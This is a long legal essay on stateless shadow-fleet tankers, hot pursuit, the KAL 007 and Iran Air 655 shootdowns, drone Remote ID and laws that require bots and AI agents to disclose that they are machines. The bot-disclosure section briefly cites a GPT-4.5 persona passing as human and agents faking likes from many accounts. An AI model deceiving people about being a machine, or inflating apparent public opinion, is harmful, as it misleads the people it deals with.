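Britain and the United States take the position that any state may apply its own law to a stateless ship. The British defence secretary said of the *Marinera* that a stateless vessel "may be lawfully intercepted and subjected to the law of the interdicting state". The reasoning is that boarding rules protect the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, so there is none to infringe when a ship has no flag state. McLaughlin adds the policy reason that states do not want places at sea where no government has enough authority to punish crimes.

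Many scholars think a state needs some link to a stateless ship before it can seize it, and *Interceptions in the high seas* (Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski, 2026) lists several of them. Plausible links would be an owner of that state's nationality or a plan to smuggle goods into its ports. One of the scholars it lists, Papastavridis, accepts that a navy may escort the ship to port, but only to inquire into the status of the ship and the people aboard. State practice is inconsistent.

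The wording of UNCLOS favours the scholars' stricter view. Article 105 expressly lets every state seize a pirate ship and lets the seizing state's courts decide the penalties. Article 109 lets certain states arrest illegal broadcasters and seize their equipment. Article 110 gives no similar power over stateless ships, although the drafters included such powers in the other two articles. The stricter view has an awkward result, however, because a navy could prove that no state is responsible for an old tanker and still have to let it leave.

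The EU instead tries to use what boarding parties learn, which its naval command suggested could support new sanctions or action in the ship's destination port. Estonia had a stronger position in April 2025, when it detained the *Kiwala*, a tanker that was flying Djibouti's flag but, according to the authorities, was not on Djibouti's register. The ship was in Estonian waters, so Estonia did not have to rely on statelessness alone for a connection to it.

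A government that takes the broad view still needs a domestic court that can hear its case. On 4 December 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the American claim to the *Skipper*, a tanker that US forces had seized in the Caribbean in late 2025 while it was sailing under a false claim of Guyanese nationality. According to The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026), the government had relied on a rule that sends cases about property in foreign countries to that court, but the judge held that the high seas are not a foreign country. The decision concerned only where the government could sue, and the government can appeal, but it had argued that no other court was appropriate.

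### The Bella 1, later Marinera

These rules were tested most fully when a tanker, the *Bella 1*, changed its nationality, or tried to, while the US Coast Guard was chasing it. American prosecutors said the ship had carried about 1.8 million barrels of Iranian oil to Asia in late 2025. It sailed with its AIS off and hid its name while transferring oil to another ship, according to *Shadow Fleet Tanker Captain Sentenced to 10 Months* (Schuler, 2026).

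The ship's claimed nationality was Guyanese. McLaughlin understood that Guyana had once registered it and then withdrawn the registration. The US government later told a court that the Guyanese authorities did not regard the registry as legitimate. On either account, the ship had no valid Guyanese nationality on 20 December 2025, when the Coast Guard tried to board it in the Caribbean. The master refused to stop and headed into the Atlantic.

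On 30 December the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull. By 1 January Russia's shipping register listed the tanker under a new name, *Marinera*, although one industry report dates a temporary registration to 24 December. Russia asked the United States to call off the pursuit and sent naval escorts. On 7 January 2026, American forces seized the ship south of Iceland under a US court warrant, with British surveillance support.

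Parker argues for treating the ship as stateless. Article 92 forbids a ship to change its flag during a voyage unless there is a real transfer of ownership or change of registry, and painting a flag on the hull is neither. She thinks the boarding was probably lawful, though she leaves open whether an online registration completed at sea could count. Also, if a ship could cure its statelessness during a chase, the right of visit would be of little practical use against any crew that could contact a friendly registry before the coast guard arrived.

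McLaughlin reaches the opposite conclusion, as do Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues. In their view, the ship's status when the Americans boarded it is decisive, and a ship that was stateless in December could have a nationality by 7 January. Article 92 permits a change of registry during a voyage if the change is real. Russia maintained that it had registered the ship under its own law, and the tribunal's rulings prevent other states from rejecting a registration merely because the link between ship and state looks weak. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues think it debatable whether a state can genuinely register a tanker online without inspecting it, but they see that as a safety problem, not a ground for boarding.

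Two other justifications also fail on the known facts. A ship that sails under two flags for convenience may count as stateless under Article 92, but the United States argued that the Guyanese registration was invalid, not that the ship had two registrations. Hot pursuit did not apply because it must begin in waters where the pursuing state has jurisdiction.

The American argument also seems inconsistent, because if the *Bella 1* had no nationality in December, it arguably had no flag to change. The ban on changing flags during a voyage does not obviously prevent a stateless ship from acquiring its first valid flag. A stronger argument would be that the Russian registration was a sham, perhaps because Russia granted only what it called "temporary permission" to fly its flag, or because nobody had really sold the ship.

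The first attempt to board therefore had a solid legal basis. The seizure is much harder to defend. The false flag a few weeks earlier might still have given the Americans enough suspicion to check the ship's papers on 7 January, but the check would have led them to a register whose government maintained that the entry was valid. Even if the ship was stateless, keeping it was lawful only if any state may enforce its own law on stateless ships, which is disputed. McLaughlin accepts that confidential information could change the assessment, and British involvement may suggest that there was some.

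The tanker's ownership is still disputed. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026) reports that a Russian company, Burevestmarin, says it bought the ship on 17 December, three days before the first attempt to board. A genuine sale on that date would support Russia's claim that the change of registry was real. The United States rejects the sale and names a Turkish company as the owner. According to MarineLink's *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap* (2026), the head of GMS, which bought the tanker for scrap, said his company wasn't really sure who had owned it before.

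The United States sold the ship for $9.1 million under an April 2026 court order, in a case that stayed sealed until August. GMS resold it for about $20.8 million. In early November the ship reportedly reached Bangladesh for breaking, while Burevestmarin was asking the court to stop the scrapping. The master, Avtandil Kalandadze, pleaded guilty to refusing an order to stop and received ten months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, the ship's nationality was never tested at trial. Even if Burevestmarin wins, it may recover only money.

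### The scale of false flagging and the move to Russia

In November 2026 the IMO's database listed 587 ships under false flags, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Almost 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags. Fraudsters build convincing registry websites, forge certificates and pose as maritime officials, sometimes for countries that have no international registry. In April the IMO's legal committee approved guidelines on how registries should verify applications and record ships' owners.

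Other counts cover different groups of ships. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) cites the data company Kpler, which found 354 ships at risk of using fake flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025. In July the British government put Russia's shadow fleet at more than 700 vessels, but many of these may have valid registrations, and not every ship with a false flag belongs to that fleet. Both series that track false flags are rising, though some of the increase probably reflects closer scrutiny, since the IMO adds ships when it receives reports.

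The fraud also harms honest shipowners, much as false white flags harm honest envoys. Companies that sell fuel to ships can no longer rely on a certificate of registry when checking for sanctions, so even a ship with genuine papers may face more questions.

European navies have begun to board more suspect ships. The EU's sixth flag check came in August (Schuler, 2026, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*), and the *Midag* and *Soufia 1* followed. Britain and France called a meeting in Paris for 4 December to consider further boardings and pressing flag states harder to remove such ships from their registers.

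Some ships have moved to Russia's register. The *Marinera* was one, and the United States seized another Russian-flagged tanker, the former *Veronica*, in January 2026. By December, The Maritime Executive was reporting that Russia had sped up registrations as the EU put pressure on the shadow fleet. A valid Russian registration removes the suspicion that a ship is stateless, and Russia can defend the ship by force. According to RUSI, Russia sent a fighter jet to protect one tanker and a missile-armed corvette to escort two more.

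Boardings may therefore lead ships with false flags to register in Russia, whose flag protects them much better. This has one advantage for other countries, because Russia then owes Article 94 duties for the ship and cannot plausibly disown it after an oil spill. Russia might not carry out those duties, however.

### Should a state that shelters such ships lose its exclusive jurisdiction?

Some registries are real but knowingly serve the shadow fleet. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal that would stop a flag state from asserting exclusive jurisdiction against other states if it is unwilling to control its ships. The ship would keep its valid registration and its nationality, but other states could enforce their law on board.

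The proposal treats exclusive jurisdiction as part of a bargain in which a flag state can keep others off its ships because it has promised to keep order on them. If a flag state collects registration fees but ignores how its ships operate, coastal states bear the risk of collisions and spills, and UNCLOS gives them little beyond a right to complain. Judging states by their willingness to control their ships, rather than their ability, also spares small countries with well-run registries, such as the Marshall Islands.

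The old precedents for refusing to honour a flag fit the proposal imperfectly. In 1826 Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities could not restrain them, "however willing" they might be. In 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag, arguing that a landlocked country could not control or protect ships. Both decisions were based on inability, the test that the proposal would replace, and both came long before UNCLOS.

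The treaty is a bigger obstacle. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues reply that Article 110 does not list a flag state's unwillingness as a ground for boarding, and that a ship which keeps its nationality cannot be boarded as stateless. They think unwillingness might at most justify action by a state whose port the ship enters. The proposal tries to avoid the *Saiga* ruling by separating the validity of a registration from its effect on other states. That distinction is coherent, but a registration that did not require other states to leave a ship alone on the high seas would give the ship little protection.

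The state that wants to board would also decide whether the flag state was unwilling. Other governments could make the same accusation for worse reasons, and the proposal tries to limit this by requiring evidence, formal reports and diplomatic contact first. Those steps may be enough with small registries. The Cook Islands took in about 50 ageing tankers trading with Russia in 2024, but it expected only NZ$66,000 a year from its registry, which gives it little financial reason to risk a diplomatic dispute. Panama has removed more than 650 ships since 2019 after diplomatic pressure. A removed ship that has no replacement flag becomes stateless, and Article 110 applies to it without any new doctrine.

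Removing a ship from a registry works poorly when another registry accepts it within days, as Gabon did with Russian state-owned tankers that Liberia had removed. RUSI wants the Financial Action Task force, the international watchdog on money laundering, to assess ship registries when it evaluates countries, so that a careless registry would damage a state's financial reputation. This would work more slowly than boarding ships, but it would put pressure on registries before they issued flags.

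Russia is the hardest case for the proposal. It shelters the ships openly, so its unwillingness would be comparatively easy to prove, but boarding them without its consent could lead to a naval clash. Until states agree to change Article 110, the proposal is better used as a warning to small registries than as authority to board a ship with a valid flag.

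## Answering when challenged: ships, aircraft and drones

The master of the *Bella 1* went to prison for refusing an order to stop, not for his ship's false flag. Even a correctly marked ship or aircraft can look like a threat if it does not answer a call, and the caller may not know whether the message got through.

### The signal before a chase at sea

Hot pursuit lets a coastal state chase a foreign ship onto the high seas and arrest it there for breaking the state's laws closer to shore. Reuland's *The Customary Right of Hot Pursuit Onto the High Seas* treats this as an exception to the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. Under Article 111 of UNCLOS, the pursuers may begin only after giving "a visual or auditory signal to stop" from a distance at which the foreign ship can see or hear it. They must then continue the chase without a break and end it if the ship reaches the territorial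 sea of its own state or a third state.

A signal to stop counts if the crew could have perceived it, even if the master pretends not to have heard. A patrol boat that sounds its siren from beyond the horizon has not started a lawful pursuit. In the *Saiga (No. 2)* case, Guinea said that its patrol boat had used a siren and a blue flashing light, which the ship's master denied. The tribunal held that even on Guinea's account the signals came too late to count as the start of the pursuit. It also said that force is normally a last resort, to be used only after signals and measures such as shots across the bow have failed, and only after a further warning.

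The drafters of the rule in the 1950s deliberately excluded radio orders because a state could claim to have sent one from any distance. Arbitrators in the *Arctic Sunrise* case accepted a radio order in 2015. This makes sense now that ships routinely communicate by radio, but it revives the drafters' concern about proof. A state that stops a ship without justification must pay compensation.

### Interception signals and Article 3 bis

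An airliner cannot stop and wait for an inspection, so the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has agreed signals for fighter pilots who intercept one. The fighter pilot flies slightly above and ahead of the airliner, normally on its left, then rocks the fighter's wings and flashes its lights to signal "You have been intercepted. Follow me." The airliner's pilot does the same in reply and follows. A pilot who cannot comply switches all the airliner's lights on and off at regular intervals. The airliner's pilot should also try to make radio contact on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency.

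Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, governs what happens if an intercepted pilot does not respond. States adopted it in 1984, and it came into force in 1998. It requires every state to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight", and an interception must not endanger the people on board. A state may still order an aircraft to land if it enters without permission. The pilot must obey, and his own country must make disobedience a punishable offence.

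Pilots therefore have a duty to answer, but the aircraft's protection does not depend on whether they do. A pilot who ignores a fighter may go to prison after landing, but the passengers, who had no say, keep their right not to be shot down. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, which a government might invoke against a hijacked airliner heading for a city.

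States that have not ratified the article are also barred from shooting at civil aircraft. In December 1988 the ICAO Council called the ban a fundamental principle of general international law, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). In a 2026 statement, ICAO reported a heightened risk that civil aircraft will be targeted or caught in crossfire.

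However, Article 3 bis has a gap because it protects civil aircraft, and people who shoot one down have often believed it was military. Silence helped support that belief in two of the worst cases, although neither crew had clearly refused to answer.

### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. The flight from Anchorage to Seoul had drifted far off course and crossed Soviet territory. ICAO investigated twice, the second time with cockpit recordings that Moscow had kept secret for almost a decade. In its 1993 findings, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, ICAO blamed the crew for not noticing that the autopilot was holding a constant magnetic heading instead of following the planned route.

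Soviet forces never called the airliner by radio, on 121.5 MHz or any other frequency. Ground controllers told the fighter pilot to flash his lights and fire his cannon to attract the crew's attention. ICAO could not establish how far away he was at the time, and found no evidence that the crew knew he was there. The pilot, Gennady Osipovich, later said that he had fired armour-piercing shells, which leave no bright trail, and doubted that anyone could have seen them.

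The crew was in radio contact with controllers in Tokyo and asked them for routine permission to climb 2,000 feet. Soviet commanders interpreted the climb as evasive action. They had assumed from the start that the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, one of which had been flying near Kamchatka. They apparently still had some doubt, but with the aircraft about to leave Soviet airspace, they did not make exhaustive efforts to resolve it.

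According to the writer James Oberg, Soviet military officials publicly justified the attack by citing the pilots' failure to respond to signals. In a second set of conclusions in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, what appears to be a Soviet or Russian commission argues instead that the rules for intercepting civil aircraft did not apply because the air defence forces were convinced that the intruder was military. This is circular, because one purpose of an interception is to find out what the aircraft is. The commission also maintains that the forces took all available measures to identify the aircraft, which is hard to accept because nobody tried the emergency frequency.

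### Iran Air 655

The Americans used the radio before the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, climbing normally inside its air corridor. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible air threat.

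Iran's airliner received eleven challenges, at least on paper. ICAO's investigators found, as UPI (1988) reported, that seven went out on 243 MHz, a military distress frequency that the Airbus had no equipment to receive. The other four went out on 121.5 MHz, which Iran Air had told its crews to monitor in the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records how those four messages described the aircraft they were meant for:

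| Time (UTC) | Sender | Description of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | *Vincennes* | "Unknown aircraft", with course, speed and map coordinates |
| 06:51 | *Vincennes* | "Unidentified aircraft", with course, speed and altitude |
| 06:52 | *Vincennes* | "Unknown aircraft", with course, speed and altitude |
| 06:53 | USS *Sides* | Bearing and distance from the *Vincennes*, with a transponder code |

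A pilot would have struggled to tell that the first three challenges were meant for him. Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case at the International Court of Justice, points out that he could not quickly work out the coordinates, and that a distance from a ship he could not see was of little help. The American investigators themselves concluded that the standard challenges were ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

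According to ICAO, only the message from the *Sides* was specific enough. By Iran's timing, it came 39 seconds before the missiles hit, about when Rogers turned the firing key, although the American timeline puts it slightly earlier. The airliner's crew spent 11 of those seconds talking to air traffic control. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported that the *Vincennes* had no means of hearing those conversations.

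Nobody knows why the crew did not reply. ICAO thought the pilots either were not monitoring 121.5 MHz so early in the flight or did not realise the challenges were for them. Iran questioned whether the ships had sent the messages in a form anyone could hear, since only one allied warship nearby, HMS *Beaver*, reported receiving them.

The airliner's transponder, a device that automatically answers radar queries with a code, sent a civil code throughout the flight. An operator on the *Vincennes* also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the Airbus. The crew then mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and someone wrongly reported that it was descending towards the ship.

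### How much does silence prove?

The American investigation cleared Rogers of negligence and listed the unanswered challenges among many reasons for his decision. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the airliner's failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent". But the investigators observed that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away. ICAO's Council called the destruction accidental, blamed it on errors in identification, and did not condemn the United States.

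Silence is evidence of hostility only to the extent that a harmless aircraft would have answered. Let *h* be the chance that an aircraft is hostile before anyone calls it, and *s* the chance that a harmless one stays silent. If hostile aircraft never answer, the chance that a silent one is hostile is

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*)

Suppose *h* is 10%. If 95% of harmless aircraft answer, silence raises the chance of hostility to about 69%. If only half answer, silence raises it to 18%. If none can hear the call, it stays at 10%, however often the ship repeats it. The silence that followed the seven challenges on 243 MHz therefore gave Rogers no reason to think that he was facing a fighter rather than an airliner. Yet little more than a minute after the first challenge on that frequency, one of his officers told the task force that the aircraft had ignored a warning.

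Two comparisons from the same morning support this. An Iranian P-3, a military patrol plane, answered a challenge by saying it was on a search mission and would keep away. Rogers's ship did not fire on it, though his team later suspected it of guiding the supposed F-14. David Carlson, commander of the *Sides*, also heard no reply from the airliner, but judged that it was not a threat to his ship based on its course, its lack of radar emissions, what an F-14 could do to a ship, and past experience.

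Rogers had a real difficulty, since waiting for certainty could have cost his crew their lives. Crowe's argument was that even without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it in the same way. That seems to be a fault in the procedure more than a defence of it. The presumption ran against the aircraft from take-off, and the main way to rebut it was to answer messages that it mostly could not hear or understand. The navy was better placed to fix this, by using civil frequencies and transponder codes, than a crew that did not know anyone was calling it. (In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.)

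### Drones that broadcast

A small drone has nobody aboard to answer a call, and its pilot may be out of sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires most registered drones in the United States to broadcast information by radio throughout the flight, under a rule called Remote ID. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive it.

A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts its serial number or a temporary session number, its position, altitude and speed, the position of the control station, the time and any emergency status. An older drone can carry an add-on module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's current position. If a drone has neither, its pilot may normally fly it only at a site the FAA has approved for such flights, and must keep it in sight. The broadcast does not include the pilot's name, but the authorities can look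 up the serial number in the registration records.

Remote ID signals a drone's identity without any exchange, but it shows officials where to find the person who can answer their questions. If the broadcast fails in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. A pilot who flies without Remote ID risks a fine and the loss of his pilot's certificate. Even then, a neighbour may not shoot the drone down, because federal law treats it as an aircraft and makes destroying an aircraft a crime.

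Tyler Brennan, a drone user and owner of the retailer RaceDayQuads, argued that the rule amounted to constant, warrantless surveillance in breach of the Fourth Amendment. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, holding that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone system during flight, since they fly in the open air and the broadcast covers only the flight. The judges contrasted the broadcast with phone records that reveal a person's movements over months. They left room for a later challenge if the government actually used the data to expose someone's private matters.

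The decision is persuasive about government searches, but the Fourth Amendment does not restrain private citizens. An angry stranger can use the same broadcast to find the pilot. Broadcasting a session number instead of the serial number does not prevent this, because the broadcast still includes the pilot's location.

### Vessels with nobody aboard

At sea, a device that cannot answer may look abandoned. In December 2016, a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The USNS *Bowditch*, which was about to recover the glider, radioed to ask for it back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed off with the glider. China said it had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. The Pentagon said the glider was a vessel with sovereign immunity, which means other states may not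 seize it. China returned the glider five days after taking it.

Iran made a similar argument in 2022. In late August one of its ships began towing a US Navy sail drone in the Persian Gulf, and let it go after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Days later an Iranian warship took two more from the Red Sea, held them overnight and returned them without their cameras. Iran described them as abandoned and a danger to shipping. In both years American crews said the drones were theirs, so the seizures continued after any honest doubt about ownership had ended.

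It is less clear whether uncrewed vessels are warships. Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that bears its national marks, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. This can be read as requiring people on board, or as allowing the officer and crew to work from a control room, since the article does not specify where they must be. The US Navy's legal handbook uses the second reading. That reading fits the definition's purpose of holding states responsible for their armed ships, but it is less convincing when a vessel operates for weeks without anyone directing it.

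Whether a vessel counts as a warship matters most for what it may do. For example, only warships, military aircraft and other authorised government craft may exercise the right of visit. Immunity from seizure is easier to establish, because UNCLOS also gives it to state ships used only for non-commercial government service. The United States can therefore claim immunity for its drones without calling them warships, provided that they are ships. UNCLOS does not define "ship", and it is unclear whether a glider less than two metres long is one. Even if it is not, it remains government property, and the lack of a crew does not mean that the owner has abandoned it.

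Merchant ships have clearer rules. In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July but is not binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the code requires these ships to comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. SOLAS requires ships to keep a continuous radio watch for distress calls, so a ship with no crew aboard must still keep one. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026).

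A coast guard that hails such a ship may therefore be talking to someone hundreds of miles away, and if the link fails, the coast guard will hear nothing. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Neither version is likely to settle disputes like those of 2016 and 2022, because the code covers cargo ships and SOLAS generally exempts warships.

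## Laws that require bots to say they are machines

A coast guard that hails a crewless ship can see the ship, but someone who answers an email may not think to ask whether a machine wrote it. The European Union and several American states therefore impose legal duties to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

People often cannot tell whether they are talking to a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it 73% of the time, compared with about 36% without those instructions. Models have improved a great deal since then. A shop assistant answering emails would presumably do worse than the judges, who knew that one of their two partners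 was a machine.

### California's intent requirement

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower than it first appears. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person who uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California breaks the law only if three things are true:

- He intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity.
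- His purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
- He does this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

If a shop's bot calls itself Anna and describes a kettle accurately, the shop has probably not broken this law. It may want customers to think that Anna is human, but it has not deceived them about the kettle. A prosecutor would also have to prove what the shop intended, which may often be hard, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026).

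The duty to disclose falls on whoever uses the bot, not on the companies that host its messages. Users who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable under this section of the law, even if the bot then lies about a product, though other laws against fraud still apply.

The definitions, reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 17940*, narrow the law further. A bot is an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". This fits a fake social media account better than an AI agent, because anything an agent does on instructions is arguably the result of the person who gave them.

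A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these limits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), bots would have had to disclose that they were bots before interacting with anyone, answer questions about their identity truthfully, and avoid passing as human in any other way. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

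California added a separate law for customer service chatbots rather than amending its 2019 law. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A violation does not require proof of intent. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027.

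If a customer asks for a human, the new law also requires the business to make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.

### New Jersey, Maine, Utah and Washington

New Jersey started from wording very close to California's, but legislators struck out the references to an intent to mislead and a purpose of deceiving, according to the amended bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *A4563*. The law they passed, in Justia's *New Jersey Revised Statutes Section 56:18-2* (2023), requires anyone using an online bot to disclose it clearly at the outset. It covers communications connected with the sale or advertisement of merchandise or real estate, and requests for support in an election. It also defines a bot more tightly than California's law does. According to Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes § 56:18-1* (2026), the test is whether a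 "live natural person" directly generates the account's actions, so a company cannot argue that its bot's posts are its own.

Maine's law covers all trade and commerce with consumers, but only where the bot may mislead them into thinking it is human. As DLA Piper explains, nobody has to prove that the bot actually misled anyone or caused injury.

Utah's main rule requires a seller that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the consumer asks, unless the seller has already done so clearly. This avoids cluttering every chat with notices, but it helps only people who are already suspicious. A second rule requires state-regulated professionals to disclose their use of AI at the start of high-risk interactions, whether or not the client asks.

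Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Ungovr's *Washington*, a summary of the state's AI laws, reports that operators must tell users the chatbot is a machine at the start of every interaction, and again every hour if the user is a minor. The repetition makes sense because someone who has talked to a companion for weeks may begin to treat it as a person even though they know it is a machine.

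| Law | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Anyone using a bot | Intent to mislead, in sales or elections | None in the bot law; general consumer law may apply |
| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | A customer service chatbot likely to mislead | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation |
| New Jersey | Anyone using an online bot | Sales, advertising or elections | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
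| Maine | Anyone using a bot in trade with consumers | The bot may mislead | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
| Utah | Sellers and regulated professionals | A consumer's question, or a high-risk professional service | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Washington, from 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | The start of each interaction, then hourly for minors | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act |

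The law's sponsors gave the New Jersey figures in New Jersey Assembly Democrats' *Legislation Aims to Protect New Jersey Residents*. Federal law also bans deceptive commercial practices in every state. DLA Piper thinks this ban will often require disclosure where a chatbot's presence is unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does.

An operator who conceals a bot faces a penalty and may have to change his practices. But no bot law takes away anything comparable to the prisoner-of-war status that a fighter can lose by hiding his weapon before an ambush. The bot laws do not cancel the operator's contracts or bar him from using bots, although a deceived customer may be able to get out of a contract under ordinary misrepresentation rules. Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so a deceived customer cannot sue under it.

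Disclosure brings a small legal protection. A person who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the California and New Jersey bot laws, and Utah does not enforce its disclosure rules against a business whose system clearly discloses that it is a machine at the start of a conversation and throughout.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people are informed that they are interacting with AI. It places no duty on the businesses or people who use those systems.

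The European Commission's guidelines, which appear in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), divide the scope of the duty into four elements:

1. **The system is an AI system.** An ordinary out-of-office reply is not.
2. **Its provider intends it to interact.** There must be a two-way exchange, though one question and one answer are enough, and the machine may start it. A spam filter does not qualify.
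3. **The interaction is direct.** If an employee drafts a reply with AI, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. The mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty.
4. **The other party is a natural person.** This includes someone acting for a company.

The fourth element excludes purely machine-to-machine exchanges. An agent that gets a fare from an airline's booking software does not have to tell the software that it is a machine. But a provider cannot avoid the duty by placing a second agent between the first and the customer, because the guidelines cover chains of agents that end with a person.

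The provider need not disclose what is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard that comes from EU consumer law. The Commission would limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies could pass for a person's does not. It is not enough that most people know chatbots exist. The provider cannot rely on the exception if children or other vulnerable people may use the system and would find it less obvious that they are dealing with a machine. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but not a police chatbot that takes reports from the public.

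Paragraph 31 covers AI agents and requires more than any of the American bot laws. An agent must disclose both that it is artificial and the person it acts for. The paragraph mentions agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts and buy things. A provider that cannot predict when its agent will meet people must build and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. The agent should also identify itself to its own principal at key steps, such as when asking for authorisation.

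A label at the top of an email would be enough to disclose that the agent is a machine. A notice buried in the terms and conditions would not be enough, nor would calling the agent an "assistant", which could describe a person. The agent must also say that it is a machine when someone asks.

The duty to name the principal has a precedent in telephone law. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 410*, California allows automated recorded calls only after a live person has given the name, address and telephone number of any business the call represents and asked whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording.

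Article 50(1) itself may not require an agent to name its principal. It requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, and does not mention anyone behind that system. The Commission infers a duty to name the principal from the need for transparency about who has delegated authority and who is accountable. That is a sensible policy, but a provider could argue in court that the Commission has added to the law. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

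The guidelines' formal adoption date is also unclear. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption would follow once all the language versions were ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. It describes the guidelines as adopted but gives only the July publication date. Adoption by early November is therefore likely but unconfirmed, though Article 50 applies whether or not the guidelines have been adopted.

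A provider that breaches the EU AI Act's disclosure rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

### Should a click carry a label?

An agent can influence people without writing to them. It can like a post from a thousand accounts, and readers may mistake the likes for public opinion. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, uses this example to argue that agents' web requests and browser actions also need labels.

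The argument relies mainly on Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. GovAI's analysis argues that an agent's actions could plausibly count as "outputs" of an AI system and that labelling them would serve the article's purpose, and it suggests that metadata would make this feasible. It also concludes that others must be able to verify who created a label and whether anyone has tampered with it, because the article requires marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Proving who is behind an agent is technically harder than attaching a label.

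The Commission's guidelines, published later, take the opposite view and exclude actions that nobody is meant to perceive directly, such as a web request or a browser action. The Commission's reading fits the text better, because Article 50(2) covers synthetic audio, images, video and text, and a payment or a click is not naturally any of these. But this leaves a gap in cases like GovAI's example, because people can see the total number of likes even though nobody sees the request that registers each one. Article 50(1) may not cover these cases either, because an account that only clicks "like" never has a two-way exchange with anyone.

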